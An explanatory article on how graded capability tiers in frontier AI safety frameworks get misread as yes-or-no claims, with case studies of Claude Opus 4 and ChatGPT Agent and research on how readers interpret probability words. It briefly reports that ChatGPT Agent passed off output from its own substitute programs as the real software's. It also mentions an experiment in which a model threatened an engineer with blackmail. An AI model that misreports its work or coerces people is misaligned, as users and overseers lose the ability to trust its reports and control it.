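# How graded AI risk thresholds are misread as yes-or-no claims

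## What a tier or a probability says about an AI model

Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models publish documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, on how they will handle the gravest harms those models might cause or help to cause, such as attacks with biological weapons or on critical infrastructure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless adequately reduced. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Most of the twelve describe levels of dangerous ability and check their models' test results against them.

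This checking usually produces results that are a matter of degree. A company may place a model in a tier, one level on an ordered scale of capability or safeguards. It may write that it "cannot rule out" some ability, or that the remaining risk is low. These are answers to different questions, and they are easy to confuse because a single announcement often contains several.

### Five statements in one announcement

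Here is an invented announcement: "We cannot rule out that our new model reaches the High tier for biology. We will release it with the safeguards that this tier requires, and we judge the remaining risk of severe harm to be low." A reader can take five separate things from it:

- what the model can do (perhaps give a novice real help in making a biological weapon);
- how sure the developer is of that (not very: the tests failed to exclude it);
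- which safeguards apply (the ones that go with the High tier);
- how likely harm is with those safeguards in place (unlikely, in the developer's judgment);
- how bad the harm would be ("severe", a word with its own definition).

Real announcements have much the same parts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in which the company rated a model Critical for cybersecurity, mentions all five in its opening paragraphs.

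Capability and confidence are hard to keep apart because developers tend to put both into one sentence. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, which was a statement about its evidence. Six months earlier, Anthropic (2026) had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Neither developer's tests settled the matter comfortably any longer, though OpenAI's statement sounds like a yes and Anthropic's like a no.

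Risk specialists use "risk" to mean likelihood and severity together. Residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place. Severity deserves more attention than it gets, because developers set different thresholds for it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. If both companies called a risk low, they would therefore mean different things.

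### Thresholds for capability and thresholds for risk

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of the form one might take: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

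Older industries have risk thresholds expressed as probabilities. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, as Koessler and colleagues report, the risk of death for a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Neither term applies to risks between those two limits, which differ a hundredfold.

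AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds because risk is hard to estimate. Analysts can estimate likelihood from historical data, models or expert judgment, but there is hardly any historical data on AI-assisted biological attacks. Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also warn that a company with no stated limit can talk itself into accepting whatever risk it faces, while a company with a numerical limit has an incentive to produce estimates below it.

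Raman and colleagues point out that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, and that capability tests do not necessarily replace an estimate of risk. Such tests can implicitly include a tolerance for risk. For example, whoever sets a threshold at the point where a model can help a novice is judging how much danger is too much. A capability tier therefore reflects a judgment about risk, but the reader cannot see the numerical estimate behind it, if there was one.

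### How three developers build their scales

OpenAI grades models' ability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It uses two tiers, High and Critical, having dropped "low" and "medium" in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* briefly defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it can give meaningful help to people with only a basic technical background who want to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological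 threat without human intervention.

A model rated High must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one rated Critical must also have them during development. The requirements for High models vary by area. In cybersecurity, OpenAI requires security controls, safeguards against misuse, and, for large-scale use inside the company, safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. In self-improvement, it lists only security controls.

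OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that can ask for deeper tests. The committee decides whether the model has reached the threshold based on all the evidence, and no single score binds it. A separate Safeguards Report describes the protections, how well they work, and the remaining risk. The committee then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Only the committee's decision about capabilities yields a tier. This is the procedure in version 2 of the framework. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it intends to revise the framework.

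Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, has four "capability or usage" thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new kinds. The third concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage with grave later consequences, and the fourth concerns the automation of research. The sabotage threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much sensitive access they give it, so a company could presumably cross it by giving an old model more access.

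The best-known labels in Anthropic's policy, AI Safety Levels such as ASL-3, grade safeguards rather than ability. Until October 2024 the term also covered models, and since the 2026 rewrite Anthropic has used it only for the protections on existing models. ASL-3 protections include programs that screen conversations for weapons-related content, access controls for trusted users, and a continuing search for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's restrictions. ASL-3 is therefore a different kind of grade from "High", which is a level of ability, although the two labels look similar. In its Risk Reports, which it undertakes to publish every three to six months, Anthropic analyses the absolute risk that remains from each kind of threat after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it.

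Google DeepMind has the most finely divided scheme. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures to reduce that risk. To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then asks what minimum set of abilities the model would need to do so. In some areas, the framework also sets lower Tracked Capability Levels for harms that are significant but less than severe.

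Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. But a model can reach the alert threshold while still far from the critical level. In that case, if the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold.

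The framework distinguishes inherent risk, which is what a model might contribute without safeguards, from residual risk, which is what remains with them. For a model at a critical level, a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use) supports the assessment of residual risk. Google DeepMind's reports on individual models keep the same division. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has separate chapters on dangerous capabilities and on safeguards against misuse.

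None of the three companies' tests for residual risk puts a figure on likelihood. OpenAI wants the risk "sufficiently" minimised, Google DeepMind wants it at an "acceptable level", and Anthropic recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI does put figures on severity, in deaths and dollars.

### A worked example

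Suppose a developer places a model in its High tier for biology. The numbers that follow are invented and cover one year.

The developer thinks it 60% likely that the model really can give a novice the help that defines the tier. There is a 5% chance that a group bent on mass killing makes a serious attempt that relies on this model. If it does, there is a 2% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The chance that all three things happen is

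0.60 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0006,

or six in 10,000. Even that is a ceiling on the chance of harm by this route, since a group that gets the model's help may still bungle the attack. Changing one or two of the numbers shows how loosely the tier and the result hang together.

| Invented case | Model has the ability | Serious attempt in the year | Safeguards fail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High tier, strong safeguards | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
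| The same, with the ability certain | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0010 |
| High tier, weak safeguards | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.0120 |
| Below the High tier, no safeguards | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.0050 |

Being certain that the model has the ability adds four chances in 10,000. Weakening the safeguards multiplies the result by twenty without changing the tier. In the last row, the developer has placed the model below the High tier, but there is a 10% chance that this is a mistake, and the model has no safeguards against misuse. It comes out more than eight times as dangerous as the High model with strong safeguards.

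The chances can be multiplied only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The 2% therefore has to be the failure rate against people determined enough to make a serious attempt, who are likely to be better than the average user at getting round safeguards. It also has to cover the whole attempt. If 2% were the failure rate for a single try, and the group made 20 independent tries, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the result would rise from six in 10,000 to about one in 100. A developer that reports only a refusal rate per request has therefore not reported the failure rate needed here.

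A yearly chance of six in 10,000 is small, but the risk also depends on how many people the attack would kill. If it would kill 10,000, the average is six deaths a year. With ten million deaths, the average is 6,000 a year, and few people would call that a small risk. Ideally, a developer who describes residual risk as "low" has weighed both likelihood and severity, but the word alone does not show how.

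### Binary claims and three misreadings

A binary claim is a statement that something is or is not so, without degrees, such as "the model can build a bioweapon" or "the model is safe". Such claims are unavoidable because a company must either release a model or hold it back, and its committee must at some point decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. Readers go wrong when they mistake a graded statement for a binary claim that the developer never made.

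One way to misread a tier is to treat capability as risk. "High capability in biology" becomes "high risk of a biological attack", which ignores the safeguards. The mistake is understandable, because developers choose capability thresholds with danger in mind, and a more capable model is more dangerous, all else being equal. But all else is seldom equal, because crossing the threshold obliges the developer to add protection. Google DeepMind's definition of a critical level includes the condition "absent mitigation measures", and without those words it would describe a much more alarming model.

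Another mistake is to read possibility as fact, so that "cannot rule out" becomes "can". In the worked example, this replaces 0.60 with 1, which changes the result fairly little. If the developer had thought the ability only 5% likely, the same misreading would have multiplied the result by twenty. Readers can also err in the reassuring direction, by taking "our tests did not find the ability" to mean that the model lacks it. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model, because techniques for drawing out abilities keep improving.

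Readers can also mistake a level for a verdict of safe or unsafe, and the developers are partly responsible. Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of its levels, and OpenAI's committee may recommend no further action if a model's scores stay below the chosen cutoffs. But deciding what is acceptable means weighing several considerations, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". For misuse, it lists what other publicly available models can already do as one consideration. If they are as capable and have few safeguards, one more release probably adds little risk. A model could therefore go from unacceptable one year to acceptable the next, with no change to the model or its safeguards, because a competitor had released something similar.

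These misreadings compound. In the example, a reader who takes the ability as certain and forgets the safeguards raises the estimated risk from six in 10,000 to one in 20, an increase of more than eightyfold. If the same reader also assumes that someone will try, all three factors become 1, and the reader now expects with certainty a harm that the developer gave a low residual risk.

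## Why developers apply a tier before they know it fits

In the worked example above, the developer put its model in the High tier even though it thought the model was only 60% likely to have the ability. A much lower probability could have justified the same choice. Precautionary classification means treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold because the developer cannot rule out that it has. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Both companies wrote that they did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold, but some press coverage left out that uncertainty.

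### The cost of waiting for proof

Suppose that a tier's safeguards cost C, whether or not the model turns out to need them. If the model does have the dangerous ability and the safeguards are missing, the expected loss is L. Write p for the probability that the model has the ability. Going without safeguards then costs p × L on average, against C for having them, so the developer should apply the tier when

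p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

With C = 1 and L = 20, the cut-off is 5%. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 2 without safeguards and 1 with them. A developer that applied the tier to 20 models, each 10% likely to have the ability, would expect 18 of them to lack it, but all 20 decisions would still be correct. A reader who knows C and L can infer from the tier that the developer's probability was above 5%, but not whether it was 6% or 96%.

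C stands alone on one side because the developer incurs the same C whether or not the model could really help someone build a weapon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of what C includes. The screening programs add a "moderate" amount of computing to normal use, and they sometimes block people with legitimate questions.

L is an average over everything that might follow, including the likely case in which nobody attempts an attack. Suppose a model with the ability and no safeguards would bring a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $200 billion of damage, which OpenAI would count as severe harm. L is then $200 million a year, and safeguards costing $10 million a year are worth having if the probability that the model has the ability is above 5%. If the chance of an attack were one in 100, that cut-off would fall to 0.5%. A tier is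 therefore weaker evidence that the model has the ability when the danger is greater.

The rule assumes that the safeguards prevent the whole loss L and that the developer counts all of it. If the safeguards prevent only half of L, the cut-off doubles from 5% to 10%. The developer may also count less than the whole loss, because it pays C itself while most of L would fall on people outside the company. If it counted only a fifth of L, it would wait until the probability reached 25%, even if the safeguards worked fully.

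Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025 was lopsided in the same way, though in words rather than numbers. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, and if it could not, it would "act as though" the model had passed it. To show this, it had to map the likely threats, produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, demonstrate that researchers with an attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, and forecast whether later improvements would change the answer. A weakness in any of these could trigger the stronger safeguards. In a footnote, the company warned that there could be a long period in which models "are not demonstrably close" to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

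### Tests that rule out and tests that show

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 divides tests into "rule-out" and "rule-in" evaluations. A rule-out test checks for something that the dangerous ability requires, such as a good knowledge of virology. A model without that knowledge cannot guide a novice through making a virus, so a low score shows that the model lacks the ability. A high score doesn't show that the model has it, because the model may still fail at some other step. To show that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer needs a rule-in test, which requires consistent success at realistic tasks and typically involves trials with human participants. Rule-in tests are much harder to run, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

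Failing a rule-out test is much stronger evidence that a model is harmless than passing is that it is dangerous. Suppose that 99% of dangerous models would pass the test, as would half of harmless ones, and that the developer initially thinks its model is 10% likely to be dangerous. If the model fails, that probability drops to about 0.2%. If it passes, the probability rises to 18%. The developer now "cannot rule out" the danger, although the model is still probably harmless. If the cut-off for applying the tier is 5%, the developer applies it, because 18% is well above that.

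Such tests also become less informative as more harmless models pass them. Once 95% do, a pass lifts the probability only from 10% to 10.4%. Something like this has happened to the public tests of biological knowledge. For the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight AI companies' biology tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and found that most of the public question-and-answer tests had rapidly become too easy for leading models. They concluded that a poor score on such a test is reassuring, but a good score is "highly ambiguous".

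When a developer writes "cannot rule out", as OpenAI did in August 2026 about an upcoming model's cyber capabilities, it is therefore reporting that it no longer has enough evidence to show the model is below the threshold. It may or may not also have evidence that the model has reached the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

The relevant threshold for Claude Opus 4 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days each drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had one of the new models with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

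The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, though every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic reports this as an "uplift" of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It had judged beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic declined to clear it because the result was too close to that threshold. That was sensible with groups this small. The internet group's score had a stated margin of 13 points either way, and if its true score had been 20%, the uplift for Opus 4 would have been above 3.

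The other results were mixed. On two sets of long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling the ability out and scores above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one set and 72% on the other. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, below the threshold for concern of 27, and did slightly worse than its predecessor. Deloitte's specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased risk at certain steps, but it still made errors that would have stopped many would-be attackers.

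Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action" and wrote that it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

The decision also had a reason largely unrelated to Opus 4's test scores. After releasing the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were required and to get practice running them. Under the rule, the benefit of practice offsets part of C and so lowers the cut-off. The ASL-3 label on Opus 4 is therefore weaker evidence of danger.

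Ho and Berg criticised the tests behind the label. Anthropic had not published the grading scheme for the bioweapon plans, so outsiders could not tell what 63% meant. The upper line, five times the internet group's 25%, came to 125%, which nobody could reach if the scale stopped at 100, and Anthropic had not said where it stopped. The trial also took place on paper, so it did not measure the manual skill that laboratory work requires or the difficulty of getting into a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic "largely justified". The tests made it plausible, without providing strong evidence, that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, and plausibility is enough under a precautionary rule.

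Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision to apply stricter safeguards in Perrigo's TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Asked about the possibility of a novice making something like COVID, Kaplan said "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, but it was close enough that "we can't rule it out".

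Perrigo printed those hedges and added that Anthropic could return to weaker protections, but his paraphrase is a little stronger than Kaplan's words. He wrote that Anthropic was "not entirely certain" that the model posed severe bioweapon risks, a phrase that would describe someone who is 95% sure. The company had only declined to say that the risk was absent. He also widened the claim in his opening sentence from one model to "today's newest AI models", even though Anthropic had cleared Sonnet 4, released the same day.

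The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude 4 models and activates strict safety standards* called the activation of ASL-3 "precautionary" and noted that it did not apply to Sonnet 4. Pastor, in *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, reproduced Kaplan's hedge but placed it under a summary stating that Opus 4 "posed several threats". Pastor also presented ASL-3 as a response to an experiment in which the model, in a fictional office, threatened to reveal an engineer's affair, although ASL-3's misuse safeguards are unrelated to blackmail.

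### ChatGPT Agent and the High tier

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. It defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

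OpenAI reasoned that small improvements add up. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and each new one improved only a little on the last, so a company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never see a reason to act. For example, if the C/L rule gives a cut-off of 5% and the probability of dangerous ability rises from 2% to 4% to 6% over three releases, the third release passes the cut-off even though neither increase is large.

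The test results were as mixed as Anthropic's. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the new model did no better than earlier ones, though all of them beat the average human score. On questions about errors in laboratory procedures, it did better than any earlier model but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. In another SecureBio task, it failed to get some biological design software running, wrote substitute programs and passed off their output as the original software's.

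Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They saw substantial potential for it to help people who already had laboratory experience. They were less sure it could help beginners, since its mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Whether it could help beginners was close to the central question for the High tier, and the experts said the real threat would be a resourceful novice who persisted.

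OpenAI's staff described the decision in different ways. *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a commentary that reproduces launch-day posts, quotes OpenAI's own post, which repeated that the company lacked definitive evidence. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, posted that this was the first model "we classified as" High, where the system card had used the word "treat". Barak had therefore dropped some of the hedging before any journalist reported the decision.

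Nolan (2025) reported the launch for Fortune in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*. The article quotes Barak's statements that "the risk is very real" and that OpenAI could not "say for sure" whether the model could enable a novice to create severe harm. But its second paragraph explains the High rating by stating that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices and enable them to create known threats, which presents OpenAI's definition of the tier as a finding about the model. Later in the article, Nolan reported the precautionary approach and the lack of definitive evidence, but called the classification "high risk" rather than High capability.

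Semafor's much shorter *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) kept the word "treating" and gave OpenAI's reason as the model's potential to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The quoted words come from a sentence in which OpenAI said it did not have definitive evidence that the model could do this. Semafor replaced that statement with "could potentially", which is still a hedge, but readers would not learn from it that OpenAI's tests had failed to settle the question.

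| Report | Headline | Opening | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, TIME, on Claude Opus 4 | Stricter safeguards only; no claim about ability | Hedge kept: "might be capable" | Hedges kept: "can't rule it out", protections may be lowered |
| Nolan, Fortune, on ChatGPT Agent | Hedge lost: "has the ability" | Hedge kept: "just maybe"; lost in the next paragraph | Hedges kept lower down: "precautionary", no definitive evidence |
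| Semafor, on ChatGPT Agent | Hedge lost: "raises" risk | Hedge kept: "might raise" | "Treating" and "could potentially" kept; missing evidence left out |

In the two reports on ChatGPT Agent, the headline is the least careful part. TIME's headline was brief but did not present a precaution as an established fact about the model. It described the safeguards, which Anthropic had certainly applied, and the article discussed what the model could do.

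Other coverage of ChatGPT Agent either left out the uncertainty behind the classification or emphasized it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk, Strengthens Safety Measures* opened by stating without hedging that OpenAI had "officially classified" the product as "a high bio-risk tool", describing risk rather than capability. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI for choosing High "even without definitive evidence of risk".

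### Can anything refute "cannot rule out"?

A sceptic can object that no experiment could refute the claim "we cannot rule it out". It describes the developer's evidence, so a developer that tests badly can always make it truthfully. It also makes the company look responsible and its product sound powerful, since the model might help terrorists. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the July launch, made a related complaint about OpenAI's security measures, arguing that the standard was so vague that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

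Anthropic did not use the phrase for everything. With the same set of tests, it cleared Sonnet 4 of needing ASL-3 and Opus 4 of needing ASL-4, the next level up. If it had wanted only to make its products sound formidable, it could have withheld both clearances. The sceptic still has a point about Anthropic's discretion. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the two sets of virology tasks, in a middle range where the scores alone could not settle whether it needed ASL-3. Opus 4 was on the acceptable side of the line in the bioweapon-planning trial. After weighing all the evidence, Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 of needing ASL-3 but did not clear Opus 4, and outsiders cannot repeat that assessment without the grading schemes.

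The underlying claim about ability can also be tested, at least in principle. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous content. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

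Too few people finished for this result to be a refutation. It is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but a moderate one is still possible.

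The effect is much larger on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A developer that saw only this result would worry more than one that saw only the first. Together, the two results suggest that in mid-2025 the main obstacle was hands-on laboratory work, which the paper exercise used for Opus 4 could not measure.

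A laboratory trial takes months, and Anthropic observed in February 2026 that more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. A claim about a particular model can therefore be testable in principle and still go untested for as long as anyone cares about that model.

The charge of self-promotion is harder to settle, because the incentives conflict. Publicity is valuable, and Anthropic said the computing cost of the safeguards was moderate. But filters that block legitimate questions annoy paying customers, and Kaplan told Perrigo that the company was anxious not to affect those customers. Ho and Berg also point out that companies have a reason to test too little or underreport danger, since a higher tier brings extra work. Readers can't infer either motive from the announcement, and a self-interested company can still be right about its evidence.

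In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Anthropic had applied the safeguards anyway, but it wrote that this uncertainty made "a weak external case" for asking the rest of the industry to act.

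## How readers turn probability words into numbers

Developers mostly describe residual risk with verbal probabilities, which are words or phrases for a likelihood, such as "unlikely" or "very low". Two people can interpret the same phrase as very different numbers. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts faced this problem before AI developers did, and their organisations assigned a range of percentages to each of a few words. Psychologists have since found that readers often miss the intended range unless the percentages appear in the same sentence as the word.

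### Two official scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, asks its authors to choose from a list of likelihood terms. US intelligence agencies have a similar list in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for analysts' writing. Words with fixed ranges of this kind are "calibrated". These are the main terms on each list:

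| IPCC term | Range | ICD 203 term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | above 99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | above 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | above 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
| More likely than not | above 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

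The two lists define several of the same words differently. For example, an event with a 15% chance is "unlikely" to a climate scientist and "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst.

Each ICD 203 range begins where the previous one ends, while the IPCC's ranges overlap, so a 95% chance counts as "very likely" but also as "likely" and "more likely than not". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that readers cannot easily tell whether the IPCC's "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins, or runs to 100%. The IPCC means it to run to 100%, but stopping at 90% is a sensible reading, since an author who believed the chance was 95% would normally have written "very likely". Open-ended ranges are useful because scientists can sometimes establish that a probability is above 66% without being able to tell how far above.

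### What readers make of climate reports

In several surveys, David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public what probabilities they took the IPCC's words to mean in sentences from its reports. In the 2012 survey, Americans' best estimates averaged 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely". Those averages are only 10 points apart, while the IPCC's ranges for the two words are at least 33 points apart.

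An average like this can exaggerate how badly the typical reader does. Suppose nine people take "very unlikely" to mean 5%, and the tenth person misreads the sentence and answers 95%. Their average is 14%, which is outside the IPCC's range though nine of the ten answers are inside it. When the correct answer is near one end of the scale, most possible errors are towards the middle, so a few careless answers can pull the average that way.

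Budescu and colleagues repeated the work in 2014 with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Each person read eight sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One was a prediction that heat waves and heavy rain would very likely become more frequent. Some people could click on a link to the IPCC's conversion table, while others saw the range in brackets after the word. Readers again gave numbers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and the pattern held across countries and languages.

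Wintle and colleagues report that people opened the linked table only one time in eight. Average agreement with the IPCC's ranges was 27% among people given the link and 40% among those shown the numbers in brackets. In the 2012 survey, agreement was 21% with no numbers, 19% with a table and 30% with brackets, so the table did not help.

Even 40% is low, given that the answer is in the sentence. Budescu and colleagues blamed the vagueness of language, differences in how writers and readers use the same words, and readers' wish to reach conclusions that suit their existing beliefs. The IPCC's notation probably contributed too. Harris and colleagues found in 2017 that people's estimates strayed less towards the middle when they saw "0–33%" rather than "<33%", which leaves readers to work out the lower limit.

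### Four ways to show the range

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the ICD 203 scale, whose ranges do not overlap. Their 924 participants, about half of them Australian, read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, they gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers had in mind.

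The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four formats. One group saw only the words. Another could click a link to the full table, and a third could hover over the word to see its range. The last group saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". This last format uses a numeric anchor, which is a number or range placed beside a word to fix its meaning.

To score an answer, the researchers compared the person's range with the official one. They divided the width of the part that the two ranges share by the width of the whole stretch that they cover between them. Suppose a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15%, while ICD 203 sets it at 5–20%. The two ranges share the stretch from 5 to 15, which is 10 points, and together they cover 1 to 20, which is 19 points. The overlap is

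(15 − 5) / (20 − 1) = 10/19 = 52.6%.

The score is negative when there is a gap between the reader's range and the official range of 5–20%. A reader who answered 30–40% would score (20 − 30) / (40 − 5), or about −29%. Narrow answers can also score low even when they are correct. An answer of 10–15% is entirely within the official range but scores only 5/15, or 33%. A low average overlap therefore does not necessarily mean that most readers were wrong, and the share of best estimates inside the official range helps to check whether they were.

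| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The table and the hovering text did little because people rarely used them. Only 47% of those with the link to the table clicked on it, and they did so for an average of two sentences out of eight. Across the whole group, that is about one sentence in eight, the same rate as in the climate study. Leaving out the people who never looked raised the overlap only to 44% for the table and 49% for the hovering text. But those who opened the table still read most of their sentences without it, so the 44% is weak evidence of how well a table works when someone consults it.

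These readers did much better than Budescu's, even without numbers. Wintle and colleagues credit the clearer scale. But their participants had already signed up to hear about a research project, so they were presumably more willing than most people to think about percentages.

The pull towards the middle was also weaker, and it reversed for the milder words. The average best estimates were 29% for "unlikely" and 73% for "likely", both slightly further from 50% than the centres of their official ranges. People still put "very unlikely" too high and "very likely" too low. The pull towards the middle is therefore a better guide to how people read "very low" than to how they read "unlikely".

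### Understanding the number or copying it

People may simply have copied the numbers in the brackets, because the researchers asked them what a phrase was intended to mean and printed the answer next to it. They cannot all have copied, since that would have produced an overlap of 100% rather than 66%, and 18% of best estimates still fell outside the printed range. But copying could easily account for much of the gain from adding the brackets.

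Later in the experiment, the researchers asked participants what seven phrases meant to them personally, with no surrounding sentence or official range. For the four phrases from the main experiment, people who had just seen the official ranges gave much the same best estimates as people who had not. Seeing the ranges had apparently helped them interpret the sentences in front of them without changing how they understood the words. However, because this question asked for personal meanings, a participant could have remembered the official range and still preferred their own. If the ranges help only where they appear, as these results suggest, a developer that defines "low" on page 10 cannot count on readers to apply the definition on page 70.

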